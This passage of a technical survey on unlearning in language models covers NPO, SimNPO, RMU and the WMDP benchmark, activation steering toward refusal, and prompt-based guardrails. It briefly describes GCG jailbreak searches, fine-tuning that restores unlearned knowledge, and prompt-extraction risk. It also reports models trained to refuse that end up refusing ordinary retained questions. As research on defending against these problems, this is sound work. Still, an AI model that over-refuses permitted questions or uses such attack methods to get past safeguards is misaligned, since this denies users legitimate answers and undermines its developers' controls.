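The first term on the right does not depend on the weights. The second is $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, the gradient-ascent loss minus another constant. At $r = 0.01$, $\log r$ is $-4.61$, and the NPO loss minus its constant is $-4.08$ with $\beta = 0.1$ and $-4.55$ with $\beta = 0.01$.

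The NPO loss cannot go below zero for any $\beta > 0$. In the previous section's single-token example, thirty steps of NPO with $\beta = 1$ lower the probability from 0.9 to about 0.03, while gradient ascent lowers it to about $2 \times 10^{-8}$.

Zhang and colleagues proved a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier, when the forget examples have little in common. Gradient ascent drifts from the original model at a steady speed, whereas under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Because a logarithm has no upper limit, NPO slows the drift without stopping it. The loss also contains no information about where a retrained model would be.

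### NPO on TOFU

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on Llama-2-7B-chat against gradient ascent, refusal training, DPO and KTO, a related preference method. They ran every method for ten epochs with five random seeds, and also ran versions with a retain term. As in the TOFU benchmark, they counted a forget quality above 0.05 as meaningful.

When forgetting 1 percent of the authors, the NPO variants came close to a perfect forget quality, but some baselines also passed the 0.05 threshold. On the 5 percent task, only NPO variants passed. On the 10 percent task, only NPO with a retain loss passed and kept most of the model's utility. Gradient ascent peaked early and then collapsed, whereas NPO plateaued after several epochs, so its stopping point matters less. The main comparison shows each method at its best epoch, which favors gradient ascent.

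They also tested larger tasks than TOFU's standard ones. NPO with a retain loss was the only method with forget quality above 0.05 when forgetting 20 or 30 percent of TOFU's fictitious authors. At 50 percent, its forget quality fell to about 0.001, but raising the retain loss weight from 1 to 5 brought it above 0.05, with utility above 0.55. A weight of 12 gave a similar result at 90 percent. They measured forget quality on these tasks using only the questions from the 10 percent task, so the scores cover a fraction of what the model was supposed to forget.

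On the 10 percent task, raising the weight of the retain loss from 0 to 2 improved forget quality as well as utility, but a weight of 5 lowered forget quality again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence patterns while NPO changes the facts. A model that has never read about an author gives similar answers, which are fluent but have the wrong details.

Their scores appear mostly as plotted curves. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, reran the 5 percent task on the same model, with a retain loss for NPO, and reported averages over five runs:

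| Model | Forget quality | Utility | Overlap with correct answers on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Retrained | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Gradient ascent | $1.9 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | $3.6 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Refusal training | $1.9 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.47 |

NPO has by far the highest forget quality, and its utility is only 0.05 below the original model's. But as the last column shows, the model's answers about authors it was supposed to remember overlap with the correct answers only half as much as they did before NPO. The utility score hides this drop because it also covers real authors and world facts, on which the model still did well.

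NPO soon became a standard baseline. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) describes it as widely used and the starting point for later methods. Zhang and colleagues designed it to work without retain data, but *CALIBURN* (2026) notes that researchers often add a retain term to protect general knowledge.

### SimNPO and the reference model

Fan and colleagues argue in the same paper that NPO relies too heavily on the reference model. Three of the four people who proposed NPO are among the paper's seven authors.

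The weight NPO gives an answer depends only on the ratio of the answer's current probability to its original one. If two answers start with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.01 and both fall by a factor of 100, NPO gives them the same small weight, although the first is still 90 times as likely as the second. Fan and colleagues call this reference model bias. They argue that it leads NPO to put too much weight on answers that hardly need unlearning and too little on those that do.

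To test this, they split TOFU's 5 percent forget set in half and fine-tuned a model on only one half, together with the retained authors. They then ran unlearning on both halves. NPO's forget quality was 0.47 on the half the model had never seen and 0.00 on the half it had memorized. In another test, NPO did better on the longer half of the answers (0.81) than on the shorter half (0.58).

Their other objection is that NPO initially behaves like gradient ascent, because every ratio begins at 1 and so every weight does too. On TOFU, much of NPO's loss of utility came in the early epochs, before the weights had shrunk.

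Deleting the reference model from NPO's weight would turn the method back into gradient ascent. Fan and colleagues instead borrowed a loss from SimPO, a variant of DPO that Meng and colleagues had designed to work without a reference model. Their method, SimNPO, replaces the ratio $r$ with the typical probability of a token in the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{SimNPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \bar p^{\,\beta}\right)\right], \qquad \bar p = \pi_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

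Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\bar p$ is the geometric mean of their probabilities. The full version also has a margin parameter, which Fan and colleagues set to zero because larger values damaged utility. The gradient is again the gradient-ascent gradient times a weight, which is now

$$\frac{2\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}} \cdot \frac{1}{|y|}$$

The gradient for an answer is a sum over its tokens, so dividing by the answer's length stops long answers from dominating the update. The weight also differs between answers from the first step, and is larger for answers whose tokens still have high probability under the model, regardless of their original probabilities.

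In the experiment with the two halves, SimNPO reached a forget quality of 0.70 on both, with a utility of 0.57 compared with NPO's 0.49. On the ordinary 5 percent task, it raised forget quality from 0.79 to 0.99, but utility only from 0.57 to 0.58. Overlap on retained authors rose from 0.47 to 0.54, so SimNPO repaired little of that damage. When Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on a fifth of the forget set to restore the knowledge, SimNPO lost less of its forget quality than NPO.

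The differences were larger on MUSE, a benchmark that asks models to forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. On the news task, the original model scored 62.9 on questions about the articles to forget, and the retrained model scored 33.3. NPO reduced the score only to 56.9 and SimNPO to 44.8. On the books task, SimNPO scored 48.3 on the questions that the model should still answer, about twice NPO's 23.7 but below the retrained model's 74.5. SimNPO also forgot too much, scoring 0 on questions about the books, compared with 28.9 for the retrained model.

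Repeated deletion requests expose another weakness of the reference model. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, made a model forget 1 percent of TOFU in each of ten rounds. With NPO, utility fell to nearly zero within a few rounds, although it had not collapsed when the model forgot 10 percent at once. They attribute this to using the unlearned model from each round as the reference for the next. When they kept the original model as the reference throughout, utility stabilized. But the developer then has to store a model that still contains everything people have asked to have deleted. *CiPO* (2026), a method for models that reason step by step, uses SimPO's loss because a reference model may still encode the association the developer wants to remove.

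### Why a retain loss does not prevent over-refusal

Yuan and colleagues also examined refusal-style unlearning, which they call targeted because the developer specifies the response. They found that neither a retain loss nor a KL penalty is enough to keep the model from refusing questions it should answer.

TOFU's forget questions and retain questions look alike, so training a model to refuse the forget questions makes it more likely to refuse the retain questions too. A retain loss guards against a drop in the probability of the correct answers, not against refusals, and refusal training hardly lowers that probability anyway. On the 5 percent task, a model trained with refusals and a retain loss still gave the tokens of the correct answers about retained authors an average probability of 0.74, but the answers it wrote itself had an overlap of 0.01 with the correct ones. The probability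 stays high because the test gives the model the correct answer one token at a time, and the later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones. The overlap is low because the model begins its own answers with a refusal.

The same measurement shows that training a model to refuse does little to remove the answers it should forget. After DPO with a retain loss on the 1 percent task, the tokens of those answers still had an average probability of 0.84, compared with 0.10 after NPO with a retain loss.

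Their remedy for over-refusal is the answer preservation loss, which they apply to the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L}_{AP} = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_r}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $y$ is the correct answer and $y'$ is a refusal drawn at random from a list of 100. The loss has the form of DPO, but without a reference model. Minimizing it raises the probability of the correct answer and lowers that of the refusal. Its gradient has a weight of $1/(1+(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_\theta(y' \mid x))^\beta)$, so the push becomes stronger as the refusal catches up with the correct answer.

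Yuan and colleagues proposed another loss for untargeted unlearning, their name for methods such as gradient ascent and NPO that do not specify a response. These methods are meant to imitate the retrained model, and they question whether that is a good goal. With GPT-4o as the judge, TOFU's retrained model gave a direct but false answer to 74 percent of the forget questions. A person who has asked for deletion may not want a model to invent facts about them. A model unlearned with NPO can also give false answers. When asked to name the author born in Kuwait City on a certain date (Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti), one answered "Fatima Al-Sabah".

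An alternative, the maximum entropy loss, trains the model to guess at random on forget-set text, as an untrained network would. It penalizes the KL divergence between the model's prediction for each token and a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of $K$ tokens, this divergence equals $\log K - H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the prediction. The loss is therefore bounded between 0 and $\log K$.

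Yuan and colleagues compared these losses on the TOFU tasks with Llama-2-7B-chat, training for five epochs. Their utility score adds three measures to TOFU's, for repetitive wording, changes in meaning and factual errors, so it is not comparable with the scores above. Forget efficacy is one minus the average of five measures of how closely the model still matches the true answers. Each cell gives utility and then forget efficacy, and higher is better for both:

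| Method | Forget 1 percent | Forget 5 percent | Forget 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO + retain loss | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.56 / 0.77 |
| Maximum entropy + retain loss | 0.73 / 0.92 | 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.95 |
| DPO with refusals + retain loss | 0.76 / 0.53 | 0.00 / 0.82 | 0.00 / 0.80 |
| Refusal training + retain loss | 0.67 / 0.77 | 0.00 / 0.80 | 0.06 / 0.76 |
| Refusal training + answer preservation | 0.76 / 0.76 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.74 |

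The two usual refusal methods appear to work on the smallest task, but on the larger ones they make the model refuse nearly everything. Answer preservation prevents this but slightly weakens forgetting. NPO's forget efficacy did not improve even with ten epochs of training. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to its shrinking weight, which keeps NPO stable but also stops forgetting early.

The maximum entropy loss has the best scores, but a model can raise its forget efficacy with any output that differs from the true answer, including nonsense. When asked about the occupations of an invented author's parents, the model trained with this loss answered with strings of random characters from the second epoch on. A broken model can also pass TOFU's forget quality test. Forget quality rose to 0.29 in the second epoch and fell back to about $10^{-14}$ in the third, though the answers were gibberish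 in both.

Yuan and colleagues also tried to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people it knew from pretraining, and measured utility on questions about other people. The original model scored 0.61. Refusal training scored 0.00 with a retain loss and 0.53 with answer preservation. NPO with a retain loss scored 0.21, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a general trivia test, fell from 0.51 to zero. Answer preservation lowered TriviaQA accuracy to 0.34, and the maximum entropy loss lowered it to 0.49.

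These collapses depend partly on how the developer fine-tunes. Yuan and colleagues repeated the tests with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. On TOFU's 5 percent task, refusal training with an ordinary retain loss kept a utility of 0.75 instead of falling to zero, but its forget efficacy dropped from 0.80 to 0.26 because the model had barely learned to refuse. Refusal training with answer preservation scored 0.75 for utility and 0.74 for forget efficacy, as before. On the 20 real people, ordinary refusal training still scored zero for utility even with LoRA.

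Answer preservation fails when little retained data is left. In a run that removed TOFU's authors 10 percent at a time, the model's utility dropped to nearly zero after 90 percent were gone. The model still answered questions about the remaining authors, but not those about real authors and world facts. Adding unrelated examples from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions and responses, to the retain set largely prevented the drop.

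## Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection disrupts a model's computation partway through, whereas gradient ascent and NPO lower the probability of chosen text at the end. A language model processes text in a stack of layers (32 in Zephyr-7B). Each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (4,096 per token in Zephyr-7B), and the next layer computes new lists from these. The activations encode much of what the model has computed about a passage.

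Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) in *The WMDP Benchmark*, along with the benchmark they tested it on. The 2025 survey by Li and colleagues is from a different group.

### How RMU works

The developer keeps a frozen copy of the model, chooses a layer $\ell$, and draws a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ with one entry for each number in an activation list. Each entry lies between 0 and 1. The developer rescales the vector to length 1 and multiplies it by a constant $c$. The result, $c\,\mathbf{u}$, stays the same throughout training and serves as the target for hazardous text:

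$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \big\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \big\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the activation of token $t$ at layer $\ell$ in the model under training, and $L_f$ is the number of tokens in the passage $x_f$. The loss is the average squared distance to the target. Every token of every hazardous passage has the same target, so if training succeeds, the later layers receive nearly the same activations whatever the passage is about.

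The retain loss compares the model with its frozen copy on harmless text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \big\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \big\|_2^2\right]$$

The full loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$, where $\alpha$ weights the retain term. Unlike the gradient-ascent loss, this loss cannot go below zero.

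The direction of $\mathbf{u}$ seems to matter little. In the first release of their work, Li, Pan and colleagues used a method called CUT, which steered activations on hazardous text towards those of a novice. They then found that CUT worked by making the activations larger, not by changing their direction. RMU replaces the novice direction with a random one of the same length and performs as well. They attribute the effect to later layers having trouble processing unusually large activations. The random directions are also fairly similar to one another, because no entry of $\mathbf{u}$ is negative. Two independent draws are only about 41 degrees apart, whereas two directions drawn evenly from all possible ones would be almost perpendicular.

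RMU updates only the MLP blocks in layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$, so 29 of the 32 layers in Zephyr-7B keep their original weights. MLP blocks process each token separately, and Li, Pan and colleagues regard them as the store of knowledge. The developer computes the loss only at layer $\ell$, which saves memory because training never has to run the later layers. After a search over layers, Li, Pan and colleagues chose layer 7 for Zephyr-7B and Mixtral-8x7B and layer 15 for Yi-34B. They set $c$ to 6.5 for Zephyr-7B and 300 for the other two.

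### The WMDP benchmark

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of over $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one. The first release had 4,157 questions, the number given in the Center for AI Safety's announcement of *The WMDP Benchmark*.

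A public test of weapons knowledge could help an attacker, so the question writers avoided the most dangerous material and asked about its precursors, its components and closely related topics. They worked from models of the stages of an attack. In biology, the stages run from planning through building and testing a pathogen to releasing it, and in cybersecurity, from reconnaissance to keeping control of a compromised machine. Experts also removed sensitive questions. Li, Pan and colleagues kept 122 of the removed biology questions as a private set. Zephyr-7B's accuracy on this set was similar to its accuracy on the public biology questions, both before and after RMU, which supports using the public questions as a proxy for the sensitive ones, at least in biology.

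For biology, the forget set consists of the PubMed papers from which the writers drew their questions. For cybersecurity, it consists of GitHub passages that Mixtral rated at least 9 out of 10 for technical detail about offensive hacking. Neither part includes the questions themselves. The retain set is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Li, Pan and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

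### RMU's scores

MMLU, the multiple-choice test of general knowledge, covers 57 subjects. MT-Bench tests conversation, with GPT-4 grading the answers out of 10.

| Model | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

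Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr-7B. LLMU, which builds on gradient ascent, lowered biology accuracy only to 59.5 percent, but it also lowered MMLU to 44.7 and MT-Bench to 1.00. SCRUB and SSD, two methods from image classification, lowered biology accuracy to 43.8 and 50.2 percent, and MMLU to 51.2 and 40.7. The test may have been unfair to SCRUB, which earlier work had shown to perform poorly when most of the relevant training data is missing, as it was here.

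The MMLU averages don't show the damage to the subjects closest to the forgotten ones. In Zephyr-7B, accuracy on virology fell from 52.4 to 25.9 percent, and on computer security from 65.0 to 45.0. Accuracy fell further in Yi-34B, from 57.2 to 22.3 percent on virology and from 84.0 to 46.0 on computer security. College biology and college computer science declined by only 1 to 6 points in both models. When Li, Pan and colleagues used RMU to make Zephyr-7B forget the two law subjects in MMLU, its accuracy on jurisprudence, which it was supposed to keep, dropped from 71.3 to 37.0 percent.

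Li, Pan and colleagues collected general biology papers and ordinary programming text as more relevant retain sets, but they found that RMU worked better with Wikitext and left the subject-specific sets for future methods. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, tried these sets with an improved version of RMU on Zephyr-7B. At 26 of the 29 layers they tested, biology accuracy stayed at 62 percent or more, so the model had forgotten almost nothing. At the other three, biology accuracy fell, but MMLU also fell, to between 29 and 38 percent. They attribute the failure to overlap between the retain and forget sets, which makes one loss push an activation away while the other holds it in place. On average, about 21 percent of the single tokens in the biology retain texts also occurred in the forget texts, as did about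 28 percent in cybersecurity.

### Reading a score near chance

WMDP questions have four options, so guessing gets about 25 percent right. A model that knew the answers and could use that knowledge would do better, so Li, Pan and colleagues took a low WMDP score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge an attacker needs. The benchmark compares the model's logits for the letters A, B, C and D, so a model cannot lower its score just by writing a refusal.

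After RMU, all three models scored near chance on both sets of questions, but above the range expected from guessing. If the correct answer letters are evenly spread, guessing would almost always score between 22.6 and 27.4 percent on the 1,273 biology questions and between 23.1 and 26.9 percent on the cybersecurity questions.

Li, Pan and colleagues ran two tests to check whether the knowledge was still inside the model. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer from the activations, on half of the questions. On the other half, the probes did only slightly better than chance at every layer. They also attacked the original and unlearned versions of Yi-34B with GCG, which searches for a string of tokens that makes a model answer a question it would normally refuse. GCG got the original model to answer in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still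 produced gibberish after 2,500. The GCG test used only two prompts, one from biology and one from cybersecurity.

Dang and colleagues explain why GCG fails after RMU, and their explanation makes that failure weaker evidence of forgetting. GCG chooses tokens by calculating how the model's loss would change with each substitution. After RMU, the activations at layer $\ell$ are close to $c\,\mathbf{u}$ whatever the prompt, so substituting a token has little effect on later layers and the search has no signal to follow. This would happen even if the unchanged later layers still contained every fact they did before. The same reasoning applies to probes on those layers, since their only input is the activations there. Dang and colleagues count the lost signal as a real defense because it makes attacks harder. They analyzed only attackers who have the model's weights, not those who can only send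 prompts.

RMU also offers little protection against someone who can fine-tune the model. Li, Pan and colleagues applied the first release's method to Mistral-7B and then fine-tuned the model on the cybersecurity forget set, and its WMDP score recovered. That corpus covers the tested material, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning restored the knowledge or taught it again. They concede that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. They designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private and can apply it just before releasing a model. Ren and colleagues classify RMU as suppression, but other surveys classify it differently.

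RMU leaves a model that cannot process the hazardous topic, whereas a model that had never read the hazardous papers could probably still answer some questions from general biology and would write fluent sentences about the rest. Dang and colleagues measured the highest raw score that Zephyr-7B gave to any token as it answered the biology and cybersecurity questions, and found that these scores were generally lower after RMU. They conclude that the model gives wrong or nonsensical answers because it has lost confidence in every token.

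Li, Pan and colleagues also note that a model may pick the right option because it memorized a paper, and that a high score does not show that it could help someone through the many steps of an attack. They warn that relying on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety.

### Why the fixed scale fails in deeper layers

Dang and colleagues applied RMU to Zephyr-7B at every layer from 3 to 31, always with $c = 6.5$. It worked up to layer 10 and failed from layer 11 on. The cause was the length of the activations. In the early layers, activations on forget-set text were shorter than 6.5, and training lengthened them toward 6.5. In the later layers they were already longer than 6.5. Shrinking them would have lowered the loss, but their length stayed the same and the loss did not converge.

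A larger disturbance is also necessary in the later layers. When Dang and colleagues added the same noise to the activations and measured how much each layer's output changed, the outputs of later layers changed less. But raising $c$ everywhere lowers MMLU along with WMDP.

Their solution, adaptive RMU, sets the target's length in proportion to the original activation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_f}\,\big\| h_{\text{updated}}(x_f) - \beta\,\| h_{\text{frozen}}(x_f) \|\,\mathbf{u} \big\|_2^2$$

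where $h(x_f)$ is the average activation of the passage's tokens at layer $\ell$. They used $\beta = 5$, so an activation of length 4 gets a target of length 20, and one of length 40 gets a target of length 200. The training software can compute the original lengths once and store them, so the method takes no more computation than RMU. The developer still has to find $\beta$ by trial, but does not need a separate search at each layer.

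At layer 7 of Zephyr-7B, adaptive RMU lowered biology accuracy to 23.7 percent and cybersecurity accuracy to 26.5 percent, both within the range of guessing. Ordinary RMU lowered both to 28.8 percent in the same experiment. Adaptive RMU also reduced general knowledge more, lowering the MMLU score from 58.1 to 55.0, compared with 56.8 for ordinary RMU. Averaged over layers 11 to 31, adaptive RMU's accuracy was 15.6 points lower than ordinary RMU's on biology and 9.6 points lower on cybersecurity.

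Dang and colleagues say that the method is effective with most layers. Their results on three other models are less regular:

| Model | Layer | WMDP biology (%) | WMDP cybersecurity (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | Before unlearning | 64.8 | 41.1 | 60.0 |
| | 7 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 56.5 |
| | 8 | 63.3 | 39.3 | 59.9 |
| | 19 | 27.1 | 24.3 | 56.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | Before unlearning | 71.2 | 43.9 | 62.0 |
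| | 7 | 29.3 | 26.8 | 60.0 |
| | 11 | 64.9 | 32.3 | 61.3 |
| | 17 | 35.5 | 28.0 | 61.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Before unlearning | 67.3 | 44.1 | 58.7 |
| | 7 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 55.7 |
| | 11 | 27.6 | 25.7 | 35.1 |
| | 25 | 57.5 | 43.9 | 58.6 |

In Yi-6B, targeting one layer brought accuracy close to chance, while targeting an adjacent layer caused almost no forgetting. In Mistral-7B, targeting layer 11 gave good forgetting but lowered the MMLU score by 24 points. At layer 31, all three models kept nearly their full biology scores. Developers still have to search for a good layer in each new model, even if they scale the target.

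Adaptive RMU also removes too much knowledge when the subjects to forget are close to those to keep. Dang and colleagues used it to remove economics, law and physics from Zephyr-7B's MMLU knowledge. At layer 7, accuracy on all three fell to between 24 and 27 percent, but accuracy on the remaining MMLU subjects also fell, from 58.9 to 39.4 percent.

### Steering towards a refusal

RMU only loosely controls how the model fails, since a random target does not correspond to any sensible answer. The surveys group it with methods that push activations towards a region where the model already declines to answer. The best known of these is LUNAR, which Shen and colleagues (2025) proposed in *LLM Unlearning via Neural Activation Redirection*.

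LUNAR's developer first collects prompts that the model already declines, such as harmful requests or questions about people who do not exist. As *TULIP* (2026) sets out the method, the developer averages the MLP output over these prompts at a chosen layer, does the same over the forget set, and subtracts the second average from the first. The difference, $r_\ell$, points from the forget set towards the region of refusal. The loss is

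$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LUNAR}} = \mathbb{E}_{f}\,\big\| a(x_f) - a^{\text{ref}}(x_f) - c\,r_\ell \big\|_2 + \mathbb{E}_{r}\,\big\| a(x_r) - a^{\text{ref}}(x_r) \big\|_2$$

where $a$ is the MLP output in the model under training and $a^{\text{ref}}$ its value in the original. Each forget activation moves by the same amount, $c\,r_\ell$, from wherever it began. Two passages that differed before unlearning therefore still have different targets, whereas RMU sends them to the same point.

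Shen and colleagues report that the unlearned model gives coherent, relevant responses saying that it cannot answer. They also claim robustness to adversarial attacks. Their method requires a model that has already learned to refuse, which they acknowledge is a limitation, particularly for fine-tuned models. *ASRU* (2026) addresses this problem in models that handle both images and text, which typically do not refuse spontaneously. It first steers the forget set's activations towards refusal, then uses reinforcement learning to help the model better distinguish questions it should refuse from those it should answer.

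### Editing sparse-autoencoder features

A developer could disturb the model less by changing only the part of an activation that carries the unwanted topic. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Some of these features correspond to recognizable topics, and a developer can alter one as the model runs without changing the model's weights.

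Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tested this on WMDP's biology questions with two small Gemma models. Setting a biology feature to zero was ineffective. They had to give it a negative value, which pushes the activation in the opposite direction and disturbs the model more. Changing a single feature made the model fail some of the questions, with minimal side effects outside biology. Changing several at once covered more topics but caused side effects at least as large as RMU's. They conclude that the approach needs better autoencoders or better ways of intervening to match fine-tuning.

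### Work on the target since 2025

Much of the later research on this group studies where to move the activations. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) tests a variant of RMU that adds a random vector to the original activation instead of replacing it. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU's random direction is not selective. It instead combines a vector of random $+1$ and $-1$ entries with a map of which activation features matter most for the forget set, and the selectivity comes from the map.

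*LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) compares targets using ROCR, a method that redirects one concept to another. ROCR lowered the probability of the forgotten answers whether the target was another real concept, random noise or a vector for refusal. A real concept gave the most stable results and disturbed the retained knowledge least, perhaps because the later layers can already process it. This is consistent with the criticism that RMU leaves the model with input it cannot handle.

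*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) hypothesizes that moving forget-set activations along the direction of a concept also gives the model behaviors and capabilities related to that concept. If so, a developer who uses a concept direction as the target has to test the unlearned model for those behaviors and capabilities as well as for lost knowledge.

RMU remained a common baseline in 2026. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) builds on both RMU and adaptive RMU. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) separately tunes RMU's target layer, the layers to update, the types of weight and the scale, so two papers that report RMU scores may have trained quite different models. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) reports that its method, UUE, reached lower WMDP accuracy than RMU on both biology and cybersecurity, with slightly higher MMLU.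 It tested both methods on Phi-1.5B and Zephyr-7B, both from 2023, and again used Wikitext as the retain set.

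## Inference-time methods

Farrell and colleagues changed a model's activations as it ran and left its weights alone. A provider can also intervene at points that are easier to reach, by changing the prompt before the model reads it, the embeddings (the lists of numbers into which the model converts the prompt's tokens), or the logits (the raw scores the model gives every possible next token). The surveys call these methods inference-time unlearning because inference means running a trained model. The original weights stay in place with everything they encode.

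### At the prompt

A language model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, used this ability to cancel the effect of training examples. They began with models fine-tuned on labeled text, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. To delete a review, the provider puts it at the start of the prompt with the wrong label, adds two to six correctly labeled reviews, and ends with the user's query. If the deleted review is "A warm and witty family film" and its true label is Positive, the prompt might be:

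```
A warm and witty family film. Negative
The jokes fall flat from the first scene. Negative
Beautifully shot and well acted. Positive
A dull sequel to a good thriller.
```

The model labels the last line with the next token it generates. A model is usually more confident about a review it was trained on than about a new one, and the flipped label lowers that confidence. The correctly labeled reviews keep the model from overcorrecting.

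Pawelczyk and colleagues tested in-context unlearning on three classification datasets and the question-answering dataset SQuAD, using Bloom models of 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters and Llama-2-7B. For each set of deleted examples, they compared the losses of unlearned models with those of models trained without them. They then measured how often a statistical attack could identify an unlearned model while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the models trained without the examples. If unlearning were perfect, the attack would also flag 1 percent of unlearned models. On Bloom 1.1B, in-context unlearning came closer to this rate than gradient ascent in 14 of 16 comparisons. Gradient ascent kept better test accuracy when there were few deletions, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 20 deletions.

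The results on SQuAD were weaker. Deleting ten examples lowered the attack's success rate from 2.5 to 1.4 percent, but accuracy fell from 72.2 to 60.3 percent. The attack had rarely succeeded on the original model, so there was little to unlearn.

Every deleted example makes the prompt longer. With 20 deletions and six correct examples, the prompt contains 26 examples before each query, and Pawelczyk and colleagues concede that larger requests are infeasible. The provider also has to keep the data it was asked to delete. In *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue that this defeats the purpose of privacy protection, and that an attacker could trick the model into revealing its prompt.

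*Answer When Needed, Forget When Not* (2024) objects that the method mainly tests classification ability rather than knowledge, and that producing wrong outputs is not forgetting. The SQuAD experiment partly answers the first objection. The paper's own method uses one round of fine-tuning to teach the model to recognize special tokens, then uses those tokens in the prompt to mark the knowledge to forget.

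In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested instructions and filters, which they call guardrails. Their first test used Eldan and Russinovich's 300 questions about Harry Potter, with GPT-4 scoring how much familiarity with the books each answer showed. They told the model to answer as if it had never known the series and not to reveal that it had unlearned anything. This halved the familiarity score of Llama-2-7B, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. The instruction worked better in larger models, and GPT-4 with the instruction scored lower than every Llama-2 model, including the fine-tuned ones.

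However, the same instruction lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense test unrelated to Harry Potter, from 57.7 to 18.9 percent. HellaSwag questions have four options, so the model did worse than random guessing. By contrast, accuracy was still 55.7 percent after 120 steps of fine-tuning.

The instruction did not change the answers on TOFU. Thaker and colleagues instead checked each answer before the user saw it. One filter used a second model to judge whether the answer contained information about any author on the forget list, and another searched for the authors' names.

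| Filter | Forget questions refused, by share of authors to forget (1 / 5 / 10 percent) | Retain questions answered correctly (1 / 5 / 10 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.95 / 0.98 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 / 1.00 / 0.93 | 0.75 / 0.10 / 0.21 |
| Llama-2-7B with a trained classifier | 0.97 / 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.93 |
| Name search | 1.00 / 0.94 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |

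The name search does well because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author. Thaker and colleagues take this as a warning about the benchmark. They also admit that their filters would fail TOFU's forget quality test, since a retrained model would not refuse in this way.

Answers to WMDP questions are single letters, which an output filter can't usefully screen, so Thaker and colleagues filtered the questions instead. Llama-2-7B judged whether each biology or computing question would suit a general college exam, and if not, the provider told Zephyr-7B to give a random wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 63.7 to 47.5 percent on biology and from 44.0 to 37.4 percent on cybersecurity. RMU lowered it much further, to 31.2 and 28.2 percent. The filter did less damage to related subjects, with virology accuracy at 48.2 percent compared with 25.9 percent after RMU. It also did better than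 RMU on chemistry, which RMU's developers had not tried to unlearn.

### At the embeddings

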